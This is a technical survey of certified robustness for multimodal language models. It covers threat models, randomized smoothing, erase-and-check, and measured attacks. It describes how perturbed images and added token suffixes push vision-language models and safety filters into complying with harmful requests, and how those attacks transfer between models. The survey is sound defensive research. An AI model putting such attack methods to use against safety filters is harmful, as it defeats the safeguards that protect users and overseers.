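# Certified robustness when language models accept images and audio

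## What a robustness certificate states and how images and sound enter a language model

Certified robustness is the area of machine-learning security that seeks proofs about how a model behaves when somebody tampers with its input. It began as a response to attacks on neural networks. Given a photograph that a network classifies correctly, an attacker can usually compute a change too slight to see that makes the network misclassify it. Researchers proposed many defences, but most later failed against stronger attacks, as *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) recounts. A robustness certificate is meant to rule out such failures for a given input. It is a proof that no change within a stated size can alter the model's decision.

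Most of the theory of certified robustness was developed for image classifiers that choose from a fixed list of classes. Multimodal language models take images, audio or video as well as text, and they answer in text. Their text input is a short sequence of word pieces, while the rest of their input is hundreds of thousands of numbers. Whether certificates can work for these models depends on exactly what a certificate guarantees and on how the model processes an image to produce an answer.

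### Saying what the attacker may do

A certificate is meaningful only with a threat model, which describes the changes it covers. According to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a threat model specifies the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For example, a safety filter is a classifier that labels an input or an answer safe or unsafe, and an attacker might want to change its label for a captioned picture from "unsafe" to "safe". The threat model might assume that the attacker can alter the picture slightly, can add up to three tokens (words or pieces of words) to the caption, and knows every weight in the filter. Full knowledge is the usual assumption in this field, according to Li, Xie and Li's survey of certified methods, *SoK* (2020). Assuming it adds no work for the defender, because a proof about every allowed input holds however the attacker chooses the input.

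Three norms give "slightly" a numerical meaning. Suppose the attacker changes only two values in the picture, one by 0.03 and the other by 0.04, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness).

- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change: √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change: 0.04.
- The ℓ0 norm is the number of positions that changed: 2.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter note that, on the 255-step scale of stored images, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255, a hundred pixels by 25 each, or a thousand pixels by 8 each.

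Text has no obvious counterpart to the first two norms, since replacing "cat" with "dog" is not a change of any particular length. The natural measure is the number of tokens changed. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the attacker two budgets at once, an ℓ2 length for the change to the image and a number d of changed tokens for the text.

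### What a certificate proves, and what an attack proves

Once the threat model is fixed, a certificate for one input might guarantee that, for this picture and this caption, no change to the picture with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5 will move the filter from "unsafe" to "safe". The certified radius is the largest size for which such a proof holds at that input, here 0.5. Each input has its own radius, so a picture that is clear-cut for the filter may have a radius of 2, while a borderline one may have none.

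A certificate does not show that the model's decision is correct. A filter can label a dangerous picture "safe" and still have a valid certificate for that label. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model decides correctly and whose certified radius reaches a given size. If a model gets eight of ten test pictures right, and five of those eight have a certified radius of at least 0.5, its plain accuracy is 80% and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 50%. Certified accuracy falls or stays the same as the radius grows. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues reported certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.

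A certificate gives a lower bound on the smallest change to a picture that flips the decision, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. If an attack succeeds with a change of length 0.8, the smallest one is no longer than 0.8. A failed attack proves nothing, because a better attack may exist. A certificate at 0.3 proves that the smallest change is at least 0.3 long, so its length is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8. Random testing will not determine the exact value either. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that a few hundred samples are enough to measure average behaviour but not the worst case.

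Certificates and attacks also give lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy over a whole test set, and the gap between them can be wide. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports both bounds for one network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. The network classifies 81.1% of unaltered pictures correctly. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, about 0.14, its certified accuracy is 69.9%, and it classifies 76.1% correctly under AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks. At 108/255, about 0.42, the figures are 40.4% and 62.6%, and the true robust accuracy lies between them. So for more than a fifth of the test pictures at the larger radius, no successful attack has been found, but none has been ruled out.

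Li and colleagues explain that exact verification of a neural network is NP-complete, so in practice the computation required grows explosively with the size of the network. Methods that scale to large networks compute a lower bound instead, which can be loose. When such a method cannot certify an input, the input may be fragile, or the method may be too crude to show that it is robust.

### How a picture reaches the language model

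The LLaVA family of open models is a convenient example because its design is simple and two of the studies that matter most here certify members of it. Those studies are by Delattre and colleagues and by Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original model, and *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the revised version, LLaVA-1.5.

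LLaVA-1.5 takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so an image is a list of 338,688 numbers. The model divides the image into a grid of 24 by 24 square patches, 576 in all, each containing 588 numbers. The patches then go to an encoder, the part of a multimodal model that turns an image or sound into vectors. LLaVA uses the encoder of CLIP, a model trained to produce similar vectors for an image and its matching caption. The encoder uses information from every patch to compute each output vector, so changing one pixel can change all 576 vectors.

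A small network, the projector, converts each of these vectors into a form the language model can use by mapping it into the space of the model's word vectors. The resulting vectors are the visual tokens. The projector was a single matrix in the first LLaVA and has two layers in LLaVA-1.5.

The user's question goes through fewer steps than the image before it enters the language model. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. A tokenizer splits the question into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up each token's vector in a table. The model then joins the visual tokens and the text vectors end to end in one sequence and uses it to compute the probability that each vocabulary entry is the next token of the answer. The system selects one entry, appends it to the sequence and repeats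 the computation until the answer is complete.

For certification, the important difference between text and images is how they enter the model. A text token comes from a finite list. The language model used in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), for example, has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so an attacker who replaces one token has about 152,000 discrete options. A pixel value is a number, and changing it slightly changes the encoder's output slightly. The resulting visual tokens need not match any row of the word table. Neo and colleagues note that visual tokens have no meaning when decoded through the vocabulary.

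Pixel values are discrete too. An ordinary image file stores each one as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest step is 1/255, or about 0.004, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Continuous" here means fine-grained and ordered. A red value of 141 looks almost the same as 140 or 142, whereas token number 141 in a vocabulary need not be related to token number 142. The rounding doesn't invalidate a certificate, because a proof that covers every real-valued change up to some size also covers the stored images within that range.

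Sound enters in much the same way. A recording is a list of amplitudes, and at 16,000 samples per second, a common rate for speech, ten seconds of sound is 160,000 numbers. An audio encoder, now usually a transformer like the language model, turns them into vectors. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026), sound and images each have their own encoder, and the attacker has a separate norm budget for each. Video enters as a series of images. In the setup of *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), Video-LLaVA receives eight frames with 256 visual tokens each.

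LLaVA-1.5 (2023) chains an encoder, a projector and a language model, a layout that *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes as typical of current models. Newer models mostly change the sizes. InternVL3.5, one of two models in *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), accepts pictures of 448 by 448 pixels, or about 602,000 numbers, and merges neighbouring patches to leave only 256 visual tokens. Fuyu and Gemma 4 drop the encoder and project the raw numbers of each patch straight into the language model, as *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* explains. Their pixel inputs are still continuous, but they have no separate encoder to certify.

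### Turning an answer into a decision

A certificate guarantees that a decision stays the same, but a language model outputs text rather than a decision. Seferis and colleagues reject treating every possible answer as its own class, because the number of classes would be the vocabulary size raised to the power of the answer's length. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens and an answer of 20 tokens, that is more than 10¹⁰³ classes. A harmless change of wording would also break the certificate, because "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, I can't help with that" would count as different decisions.

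Their remedy is to add a judge, usually a second language model, that sorts the model's answers into a few groups. In the first of three versions they describe, the judge labels each answer harmful or harmless. For a robot, it matches the text to one of a fixed set of commands, such as opening the gripper. In the general case, it groups answers that have the same meaning. A safety filter of the kind that Delattre and colleagues certify needs no judge because it already outputs "safe" or "unsafe".

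The drawback is that the proof covers only the label. Within the certified radius, the answer may vary in wording, factual content or usefulness, as long as the judge still classifies it as harmless.

Judges also make mistakes. Seferis and colleagues show that when answers fall into two groups and the judge errs less than half the time, the certified radius remains valid for the true labels. Their argument assumes that the judge is equally likely to err in either direction. If the judge sometimes passes a harmful answer but never flags a harmless one, the model will look more reliably harmless than it is, and the radius could be too large. It is safer to read the certificate as covering the model and the judge together, as one system whose output is the judge's label. This weaker claim needs no assumption about the judge's accuracy.

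### The smoothed model and the bound on p_A

Most work on large models uses randomized smoothing because it needs no access to the inside of the network. The method replaces the model with a smoothed version. To decide about an image, the smoothed version runs the original model on many copies of the image, each with independent random noise added to every pixel, and counts how often each decision comes up. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ (sigma). Seferis and colleagues use σ = 0.5 with LLaVA 1.6, which is half the distance from black to full brightness, so the copies are very grainy.

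The certificate depends on p_A, the probability that the model gives the decision in question on a noisy copy. Suppose the filter labels 97% of all possible noisy copies "unsafe". If an attacker changes the original picture slightly, the distribution of noisy copies shifts by the same small amount and still overlaps almost entirely with the old one. This limits how far the 97% can fall, whatever the network does with any single copy. The smoothed decision stands as long as the share stays above a threshold τ (tau), which is one half under a majority vote. A larger p_A therefore allows a larger change to the picture. For Gaussian noise and a majority vote, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

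The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model. If someone certifies a filter this way but then runs the unsmoothed filter once on each picture without adding noise, the guarantee does not cover the results.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, because that would take infinitely many copies. One draws n copies, counts the results, and derives a lower bound that is too high with probability at most α. The standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) writes as a quantile of the Beta distribution. If 990 of 1,000 copies come out "unsafe" and α is 0.001, the bound on p_A is about 0.976, lower than the observed 0.99. When all n copies agree, the bound is α^(1/n), which for the same α gives 0.933 with 100 copies, 0.993 with 1,000 and 0.9993 with 10,000. Simpler approximate intervals exist,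 but *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) warns that they can overstate robustness when samples are few or probabilities are extreme, and large radii require probabilities close to 1.

Cohen and colleagues first draw 100 copies to guess the most common decision, then draw a fresh 100,000 to compute a lower bound on its probability. If the bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains and issues no certificate.

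Certificates are therefore either deterministic or probabilistic. The CIFAR-10 figures above rest on a deterministic method, which bounds how fast the network's output can change and never certifies an input that is not robust. Smoothing gives a certificate that holds with probability at least 1 − α. The chance of error comes from the defender's noise samples, which the attacker does not control, and the defender can make it as small as they like by using more noisy copies. This chance applies to each input separately, so at α = 0.001, someone who certifies a thousand pictures should allow for one wrong certificate.

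## Why a continuous input gives an attacker more room

Slight changes to an image can reduce an undefended multimodal model's captioning score almost to zero. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), who measured this drop in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attribute it to image spaces that are "continuous, high-dimensional" and much easier to manipulate than text. That description covers several different ideas. An image has more possible variants than a caption, an attacker can search them faster, many tiny changes can add up to a large one, and an image can put the model into states that no text produces. Some of these limit what a certificate can prove, while others affect only how soon somebody finds an attack.

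### Counting the variants

An attacker who may append 20 tokens to a prompt, from a vocabulary of 32,000, can choose among 32,000²⁰ suffixes, or about 10⁹⁰. If the attacker may instead shift every value of a 336 by 336 colour image by up to 8 of its 255 steps in either direction, each of the image's 338,688 values has 17 options. That gives about 17 to the power 338,688 variants, a number with more than 416,000 digits.

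This comparison proves very little. It depends on the budgets, because an attacker who may write about 92,500 tokens of text has as many options as the one who alters the image. More importantly, the count doesn't measure what effect the variants have. For example, if a filter looks only at a picture's average brightness and no value moves by more than 8/255 (about 0.03), the average can't move by more than that either. None of those variants can then change the filter's decision on a picture whose average is 0.1 away from the threshold. With text, inserting the word "not" may be enough to reverse a decision, even though a ten-token caption allows only about 350,000 one-token insertions.

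### Finding a damaging change

An attacker must also find a variant that works, and the network's gradient makes this much easier for images. One backward pass gives the rate at which the output changes with each of the 338,688 values, and the attacker can move all of them a little in the useful direction and still have a valid image. Tokens have gradients too, but these point towards vectors that match no entry in the word table, so the attacker has to return to real tokens and try them out. With 20 positions and 32,000 entries, there are 640,000 ways to replace one token and nearly 200 billion ways to replace two.

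Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, searched for images that make a model comply with harmful requests. The search succeeded on every model they attacked and took fewer than 500 gradient steps, whether or not the language model had gone through safety training. Attacking eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one. They ran no matching search over text, so these figures don't show how much less compute the image search needs.

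Searching over text is slower but can still succeed. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, found token suffixes with success rates of up to 100% on some multimodal models. The speed of the search affects how soon an attacker finds a weakness, not whether it exists, so a slow search doesn't justify a larger certified radius for a channel.

### Small changes that add up

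Summation does bear on certificates. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, set out the argument for a linear score, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_D x_D, where x is the list of D input values and w is the list of weights. The attacker adds a change δ in which no entry is larger than ε, which is an ℓ∞ budget. The score then shifts by

w·δ = w₁δ₁ + … + w_D δ_D ≤ ε(|w₁| + … + |w_D|) = ε‖w‖₁.

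The attacker reaches this limit by moving every value by the full ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, so that all D terms have the same sign.

If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by ε, the terms mostly cancel. The shift in the score has mean zero and variance ε²(w₁² + … + w_D²), so its typical size is ε‖w‖₂. The worst-case shift is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times as large. This ratio is √D when all the weights have the same magnitude, about 0.8√D when they follow a normal distribution, and 1 when the score depends on a single pixel.

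LLaVA-1.5 takes 338,688 input values, so √D is 582. If every weight is plus or minus 1/582 and ε is 8/255, a random change typically shifts the score by about 0.03, while the worst change shifts it by about 18, which is √D times as much. For a ten-second recording with 160,000 values, √D is 400. The ratio is also √D under an ℓ2 budget, because the worst change points exactly along w, and a random direction in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to w.

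An attacker who replaces d tokens also gets a sum, but it has only d terms, and the attacker must choose each from a fixed list. A single term may still be very large, for example when the new token is "not".

In an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, training a network on random changes to its inputs did little to protect it against worst-case ones. The network originally misclassified 89.4% of adversarially altered handwritten digits. Training on digits altered in this way reduced the error to 17.9%. When they trained on random noise of the same maximum size instead, the error was 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another.

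In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) prove that the damage grows with the square root of the input size D for a broad class of networks at the start of training, assuming that the weights are independent. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth proportional to D, since the worst shift is εmD when the average weight has a fixed size m. But engineers start training with smaller weights when each neuron has more inputs, typically of size about 1/√D, to keep the neurons' outputs at a steady level. The worst shift is then the sum of D terms of size ε/√D, which is ε√D. The proof doesn't extend to networks with residual connections, which are shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. Transformers such as CLIP's image encoder have these connections.

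To see what happens after training, they enlarged the 32 by 32 pictures of CIFAR-10 to sizes up to 256 by 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks of nearly the same design on each size. The largest pictures have 64 times as many values as the originals but no new information. Accuracy on pictures without adversarial changes stayed the same across sizes, but the gradients grew with √D and the networks became more vulnerable to attack.

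Then they trained networks on attacked pictures, which is called adversarial training. As they strengthened this training, the networks' vulnerability depended less on picture size and finally not at all, though accuracy began to fall at about that point. This is also a good test of the counting argument, because the number of variants rose enormously with picture size, yet the robustly trained networks were no easier to attack. On real photographs of 256 by 256 pixels in 12 classes, adversarial training gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness at full resolution than on shrunken copies.

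Deep networks are not linear, and two papers object to the linear argument. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that linear classifiers don't always suffer from adversarial examples. This is consistent with the formula, which implies that a linear classifier is safe at any input whose score is further than ε‖w‖₁ from the threshold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) raises a more serious objection. Many networks are made up of linear pieces, and this paper found that the path from a picture to its adversarial version crosses many of them, more than a path in a random direction does. One set of weights therefore cannot describe the whole path.

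But a path can cross many pieces with similar slopes, and the sum then remains a good approximation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found an almost one-to-one relationship between the size of a network's gradients and its measured vulnerability. However, they used changes of at most 0.5% of the pixel range, and a budget of 8/255 is about six times that. At that budget, the argument explains why adversarial changes do so much more harm than random ones, but it is unlikely to predict the exact damage.

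### Pictures that land where text does not

Besides the problems they share with ordinary image classifiers, multimodal language models have one that comes from how they learn to refuse. According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), they typically inherit this ability from a language model that learned it on text, and receive little safety training with images. Text input can only use vectors from the word table, but visual tokens can lie far from all of them. Researchers call this separation between image and text vectors the modality gap.

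*MMAligner* (2026) gave four open models unsafe requests, once as text alone and once with part of the request in an image. The refusal rate fell by an average of 31.61% with the image. Unclear intent in the image versions is unlikely to explain most of the drop, because two other models compared the versions and judged that 97% and 98% of the unsafe pairs had the same intent.

It is harder to establish whether the position of the vectors causes this, because the two findings below are correlations. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) built a reference region from the vectors of unsafe keywords and measured how closely visual tokens aligned with it at each layer. The alignment was consistently lower in attacks that succeeded than in those the model refused. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) found that models with a larger modality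 gap were more likely to answer harmful prompts unsafely, and that the gap arises in pretraining and persists through fine-tuning.

Two experiments changed the vectors directly. In *ETA* (2024), replacing each visual token with the nearest text vector cut the rate of unsafe answers by a modest 7%. The replacement also discards detail from the picture, which might itself prevent some harmful answers. *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) added the internal states from a text to those from an image. This made the model markedly safer on toxic images, especially when the states were added in the layers that trigger refusal. This result is better evidence that misaligned internal states are part of the cause.

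The text-trained safety mechanism still responds to images, but unreliably. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* reports that directions in a model's internal space that govern refusal also work on multimodal inputs, even when they are extracted from text alone. It also finds that some models shift image inputs towards refusal whether or not they are harmful.

This poses a different problem for certification than summation does. The attacks in these studies can use an ordinary image that carries part of the request, without any imperceptible change to it. If a model complies with such a harmful request, its decision is wrong before anyone alters the image, and a larger certified radius would not fix it.

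### An attacker who controls both channels

Many applications let the same person supply both the picture and the text. Suppose an attacker may change the picture by at most ε and the text by at most d tokens. The attacker may also leave either one unchanged, so every attack within these limits on the picture alone or the text alone is also a permitted joint attack.

The largest image radius at which a decision is actually safe shrinks or stays the same as the allowed text change d grows. A joint certificate for ε and d also certifies the image alone at ε and the text alone at d, so neither value can exceed the best possible single-channel guarantee. A loose image-only method might certify a smaller radius than a tight joint method, but the joint certificate is then also the better image-only certificate.

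An attack that changes both the image and the text can also succeed where changing only one would fail. Suppose a filter's score is 1.0 above its threshold, and that the worst permitted image lowers it by 0.6 and the worst permitted text by 0.5. Neither alone flips the decision, but if the two effects add, the score falls by 1.1 and the decision flips. Separate certificates for image and text therefore don't guarantee robustness when both change, which requires its own proof.

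An image radius of 0.5 and a text budget of three tokens can't be ranked as guarantees, because they have no common scale. Two pixel norms can be related, at least by a bound, since a change with an ℓ∞ norm of ε has an ℓ2 norm of at most ε√D. Comparing pixels with tokens would require some other measure. Counting variants is a bad one, for the reasons given above, and the shift in the model's score depends on the model. Human judgement doesn't settle the comparison either, because a faint change to a picture almost never alters the right answer, while one new word may alter it completely, in which case the model should change its decision.

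Two joint certificates are comparable when one is at least as large as the other in both budgets. For example, a certificate for radius 0.5 and three tokens is stronger than one for radius 0.25 and two tokens. But a certificate for radius 0.5 and one token is not comparable to one for radius 0.25 and three tokens, so choosing between them requires deciding which channel is more exposed.

### How much robustness tests have found

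Without a proof, the best available evidence comes from attacking models and measuring how well they still perform. Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 after replacing its CLIP encoder with adversarially trained ones. They used 500 random images from each of two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets, and assumed an attacker who has the model's weights and wants any wrong output. The table shows average scores on unaltered images and under their strongest attack, which was limited to an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255. Caption scores use CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100. Answer scores are percentages.

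| Image encoder | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Answers, unaltered | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no defence | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
| Robust CLIP, retrained | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarially trained on web images with captions | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with adversarial training of the language model too | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

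Robust CLIP, the older approach, is a version of CLIP's encoder that Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024. Developers can put it into an existing model without retraining the rest, because its training keeps its vectors close to the original encoder's. Malik and colleagues argue that this requirement limits how robust the encoder can become. AdvXLCLIP-L has no such requirement, but the language model has to learn to work with it. Malik and colleagues retrained the version of Robust CLIP in the table for larger pictures, so its scores may differ from those in the 2024 paper.

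The kind of training data also seems to matter. The ViT-B/16 encoder, which was trained on attacked ImageNet pictures without captions, does worse than Robust CLIP in every column. The order of training matters too. When Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to a LLaVA model that still had the ordinary CLIP encoder, its caption score on unaltered pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and it still scored zero under the strongest attack.

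Testing with a weaker attack would have made the models look more robust than they are. Robust CLIP's average caption score at 8/255 is 39.0 under a single standard attack and 13.0 under the stronger combination of attacks, and a better attack might lower it further. Even without a better attack, the best model loses more than half of its caption score to changes of about 3% of the pixel range.

Adding a second encoder to a model doesn't help if that encoder is fragile. On one captioning dataset, at a perturbation size of 4/255, a model with a robust encoder scored 93.2, one with ordinary CLIP scored 12.4, and one with both scored 18.1. The robust encoder still supplied good vectors, but the attacker could mislead the language model through the CLIP encoder.

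Adding random noise to each picture before an undefended model processes it takes little compute and worked surprisingly well, raising the model's scores under attack from nearly zero to about the level of the robust models. The gain held up against an attacker who knew about the noise and prepared for it, although Malik and colleagues caution that it doesn't extend to attackers who know everything and adapt fully. An adversarial change depends on thousands of coordinated adjustments, and noise apparently disrupts them. Randomized smoothing also uses noise, but derives a proof of robustness from it.

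Most of this evidence is about images. Of the 65 studies tabulated in Jain and colleagues' survey, 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio. The summation argument also applies to sound waves, but there are far fewer measurements of multimodal models' robustness to audio attacks.

### Attacks that fail on other models

In tests on more than 40 open models, Schaeffer and colleagues found that attack images worked on the models they were built against but mostly had little or no effect on others, even when two models had the same image encoder or the same language model. Building an image against eight models together didn't help against a ninth. Altered pictures that fool one image classifier, by contrast, often fool others.

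In these experiments, attack images transferred only between closely related models. On models that differed from the attacked one only in having extra training data, a judge model's score for harmful help rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. An image built against eight near-copies of a target worked almost as well on the target as a direct attack. Attacks that transfer more widely may still exist, according to the paper.

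Gupta and colleagues suggest that text is an input these models share, while a picture acts more like an intervention in one model's private internal representation. They consider two networks that compute exactly the same function, except that the second stores its internal vectors in a randomly rotated form. Any change to the shared input affects both equally. But a change to the internal vectors that is ideal for attacking the first network is a random direction in the second. It is as likely to hurt the attack as to help it, and the average size of its effect is about √(2/(πH)) of the original, where H is the number of internal dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that is a little over 1%. The summation argument therefore also limits the attacker, because the terms add up only if their signs are right, and signs that fit one model are close to random for another.

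Gupta and colleagues admit that real models differ by more than a rotation, but their experiments fit the pattern. Text suffixes built against two models worked on some of 14 others, with success rates from 0 to 100%. Image vectors measured just after the projector were dissimilar for every pair of models. When the attack changed those vectors directly, bypassing the encoder and projector, it did transfer.

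Malik and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the claim that a shared encoder makes no difference. They conclude that the encoder largely determines whether a picture altered to attack one model also works on another. Pictures built at 8/255 against the model with Robust CLIP cut the ordinary CLIP model's score on one captioning dataset from 126.5 to 44.9. Pictures built against the ordinary CLIP model had almost no effect on the Robust CLIP model, whose score fell from 117.9 to 114.1. The two groups tested different things, which may explain the disagreement. An attacker can spoil a caption just by making the encoder misrepresent the picture, and related encoders may make similar errors. To get a harmful answer, the attacker needs one specific response from the language model, which depends on much more than the encoder.

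*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports jailbreak images that transfer between models, which weakens the earlier finding that they transfer poorly. It attributes the earlier failures largely to attacks that overfit one model. Poor transfer protected only models whose weights are secret, and it doesn't affect a certified radius, which holds even against an attacker who knows the weights.

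## What can be certified when the input is text alone

Many attacks on language models add text to a harmful request, and a defender can undo an addition by deleting it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) bases a certificate on this fact. Its method, erase-and-check, protects a safety filter against an attacker who adds up to d tokens to a harmful prompt to get it labeled safe.

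### Deleting whatever the attacker may have added

Erase-and-check runs the filter on the prompt and on every version of it with up to d tokens deleted. If the filter flags any of them, the system labels the prompt harmful. Suppose the filter flags "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb", but an attacker appends six tokens of gibberish that make the filter label the whole text safe. With d = 10, one of the versions has exactly those six tokens deleted, which leaves the original request, and the filter flags it.

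The proof holds for any filter and any way of choosing the added tokens, including future attacks. The certified accuracy on harmful prompts is therefore at least the filter's accuracy on the same prompts before anyone tampers with them. Kumar and colleagues measured 92% for a filter made by prompting Llama 2, on 520 requests from the AdvBench collection. DistilBERT, a small classifier they had trained for the task, reached 100% on 120 held-out requests. Without the deletions, 12 added tokens cut DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

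The guarantee covers only attacks that add text. If the attacker replaces a word of the request, deleting words cannot restore the original. Deletion also cannot undo an attack that slightly shifts every pixel of a picture.

The certified accuracy is the same for every d, but the amount of computation depends on d and on where the attacker may put the added tokens. The table gives the number of versions to check when d is 20 and the input length L is 35, with 15 tokens from the original request and 20 added by the attacker.

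| Attack | Where the added tokens go | Versions to check | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | One block at the end | 21 | d |
| Insertion | One block anywhere | 511 | L × d |
| Infusion | Anywhere, singly or together | About 29 billion | L to the power d |

Checking for insertions of k separate blocks takes on the order of (L × d)ᵏ checks. Using DistilBERT on one GPU, Kumar and colleagues checked each prompt in 0.3 seconds for insertions of up to 30 tokens. Infusions took 4.6 seconds at four tokens and 28 seconds at six. They measured these times on harmless prompts of about 14 tokens, and longer prompts take much longer. Deleting up to six tokens gives about 6,500 versions of a 14-token prompt and two million versions of a 35-token one.

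Each extra version is also another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. If each version had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrongly flagged, the filter would flag a harmless 35-token prompt about 2% of the time in the suffix case and 40% of the time in the insertion case. Real errors are not independent, and Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT to accept shortened harmless prompts. It passed 98% of harmless prompts in the suffix case, 98.3% with insertions of up to 30 tokens and 99.2% with infusions of up to six. The Llama 2 filter passed 97% in the suffix case at d = 20, but its accuracy fell faster for insertions.

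False alarms were measured on easy harmless prompts. ChatGPT generated these prompts, and a typical one is a request to describe the life and contributions of Marie Curie. Prompts that mention something dangerous for a good reason are harder to classify correctly, because deleting words can remove that reason. For example, deleting the first two words of "Do not explain how to make a bomb" leaves a harmful request.

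The method depends on treating a request as harmful if even one of its versions is flagged. Kumar and colleagues worked out that if a majority of the versions had to be flagged, as in ordinary randomized smoothing, the longest certifiable suffix would be at most half of d, and also less than the number of versions of the original request that the filter flags. That number is often small, because a short request stops being recognisably harmful after a few deletions.

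### Random masks and random words

Smoothing can handle an attacker who replaces tokens, which erase-and-check cannot. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, studied two kinds of noise for text. Masking hides each token with probability β. Random replacement exchanges each token, with the same probability β, for another one drawn from the whole vocabulary. In both cases p_A is the probability that the filter flags a noisy copy of a harmful prompt, and the certified radius counts replaced tokens. (For small models and fixed lists of synonyms, interval bounds are an alternative.)

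The certificate must bound how far p_A can fall after the attack, without any knowledge of how the filter works. In a small example that illustrates the argument, the vocabulary has four words and the attacker changes one word of the prompt from "bomb" to "cake". The noise keeps the word in that position with probability 0.7 and changes it to each of the other three with probability 0.1.

| Word after the noise | Probability before the attack | Probability after the attack | Ratio, after to before |
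|---|---|---|---|
| bomb | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1/7 |
| lamp | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| tent | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| cake | 0.1 | 0.7 | 7 |

Suppose the defender has measured p_A = 0.9. Many different filters would give this figure, and the defender looks for the one that would flag the fewest noisy copies after the attack. That filter flags outcomes that were common before the attack and are rare after it, so the defender takes outcomes from the table, lowest ratio first, until their probabilities before the attack add up to 0.9. "Bomb" has probability 0.7 before the attack and 0.1 after it. "Lamp" and "tent" together have probability 0.2 both before and after. The worst filter therefore flags 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 of the noisy copies after the attack. A filter that flagged "cake" instead of "lamp" would have the same p_A but would still flag 0.9 of them.

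The real filter is one of the candidates, so it can't do worse than 0.3. This is enough for a threshold of 0.25 but not for a majority vote. If p_A were 0.95, the worst filter would also have to flag "cake" half the time, which adds 0.35 and raises the bound to 0.65, enough for a majority vote.

Ordering outcomes by this ratio comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics about the best test for telling two distributions apart. Chen and colleagues describe the same calculation as a fractional knapsack problem. Each outcome is an item whose weight is its probability before the attack and whose value is its probability after it. The task is to fill a knapsack to weight p_A with the lowest total value, and items may be split. Someone who knows only p_A cannot prove a better bound, because the worst filter in the calculation is consistent with that p_A. If the filter always answers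 yes or no, items cannot be split, and the bound can improve. But that version can take exponentially long to solve, so Chen and colleagues used the fractional one in their experiments.

The radius formula for Gaussian noise on an image follows from the same ordering.

### The ceiling on masking

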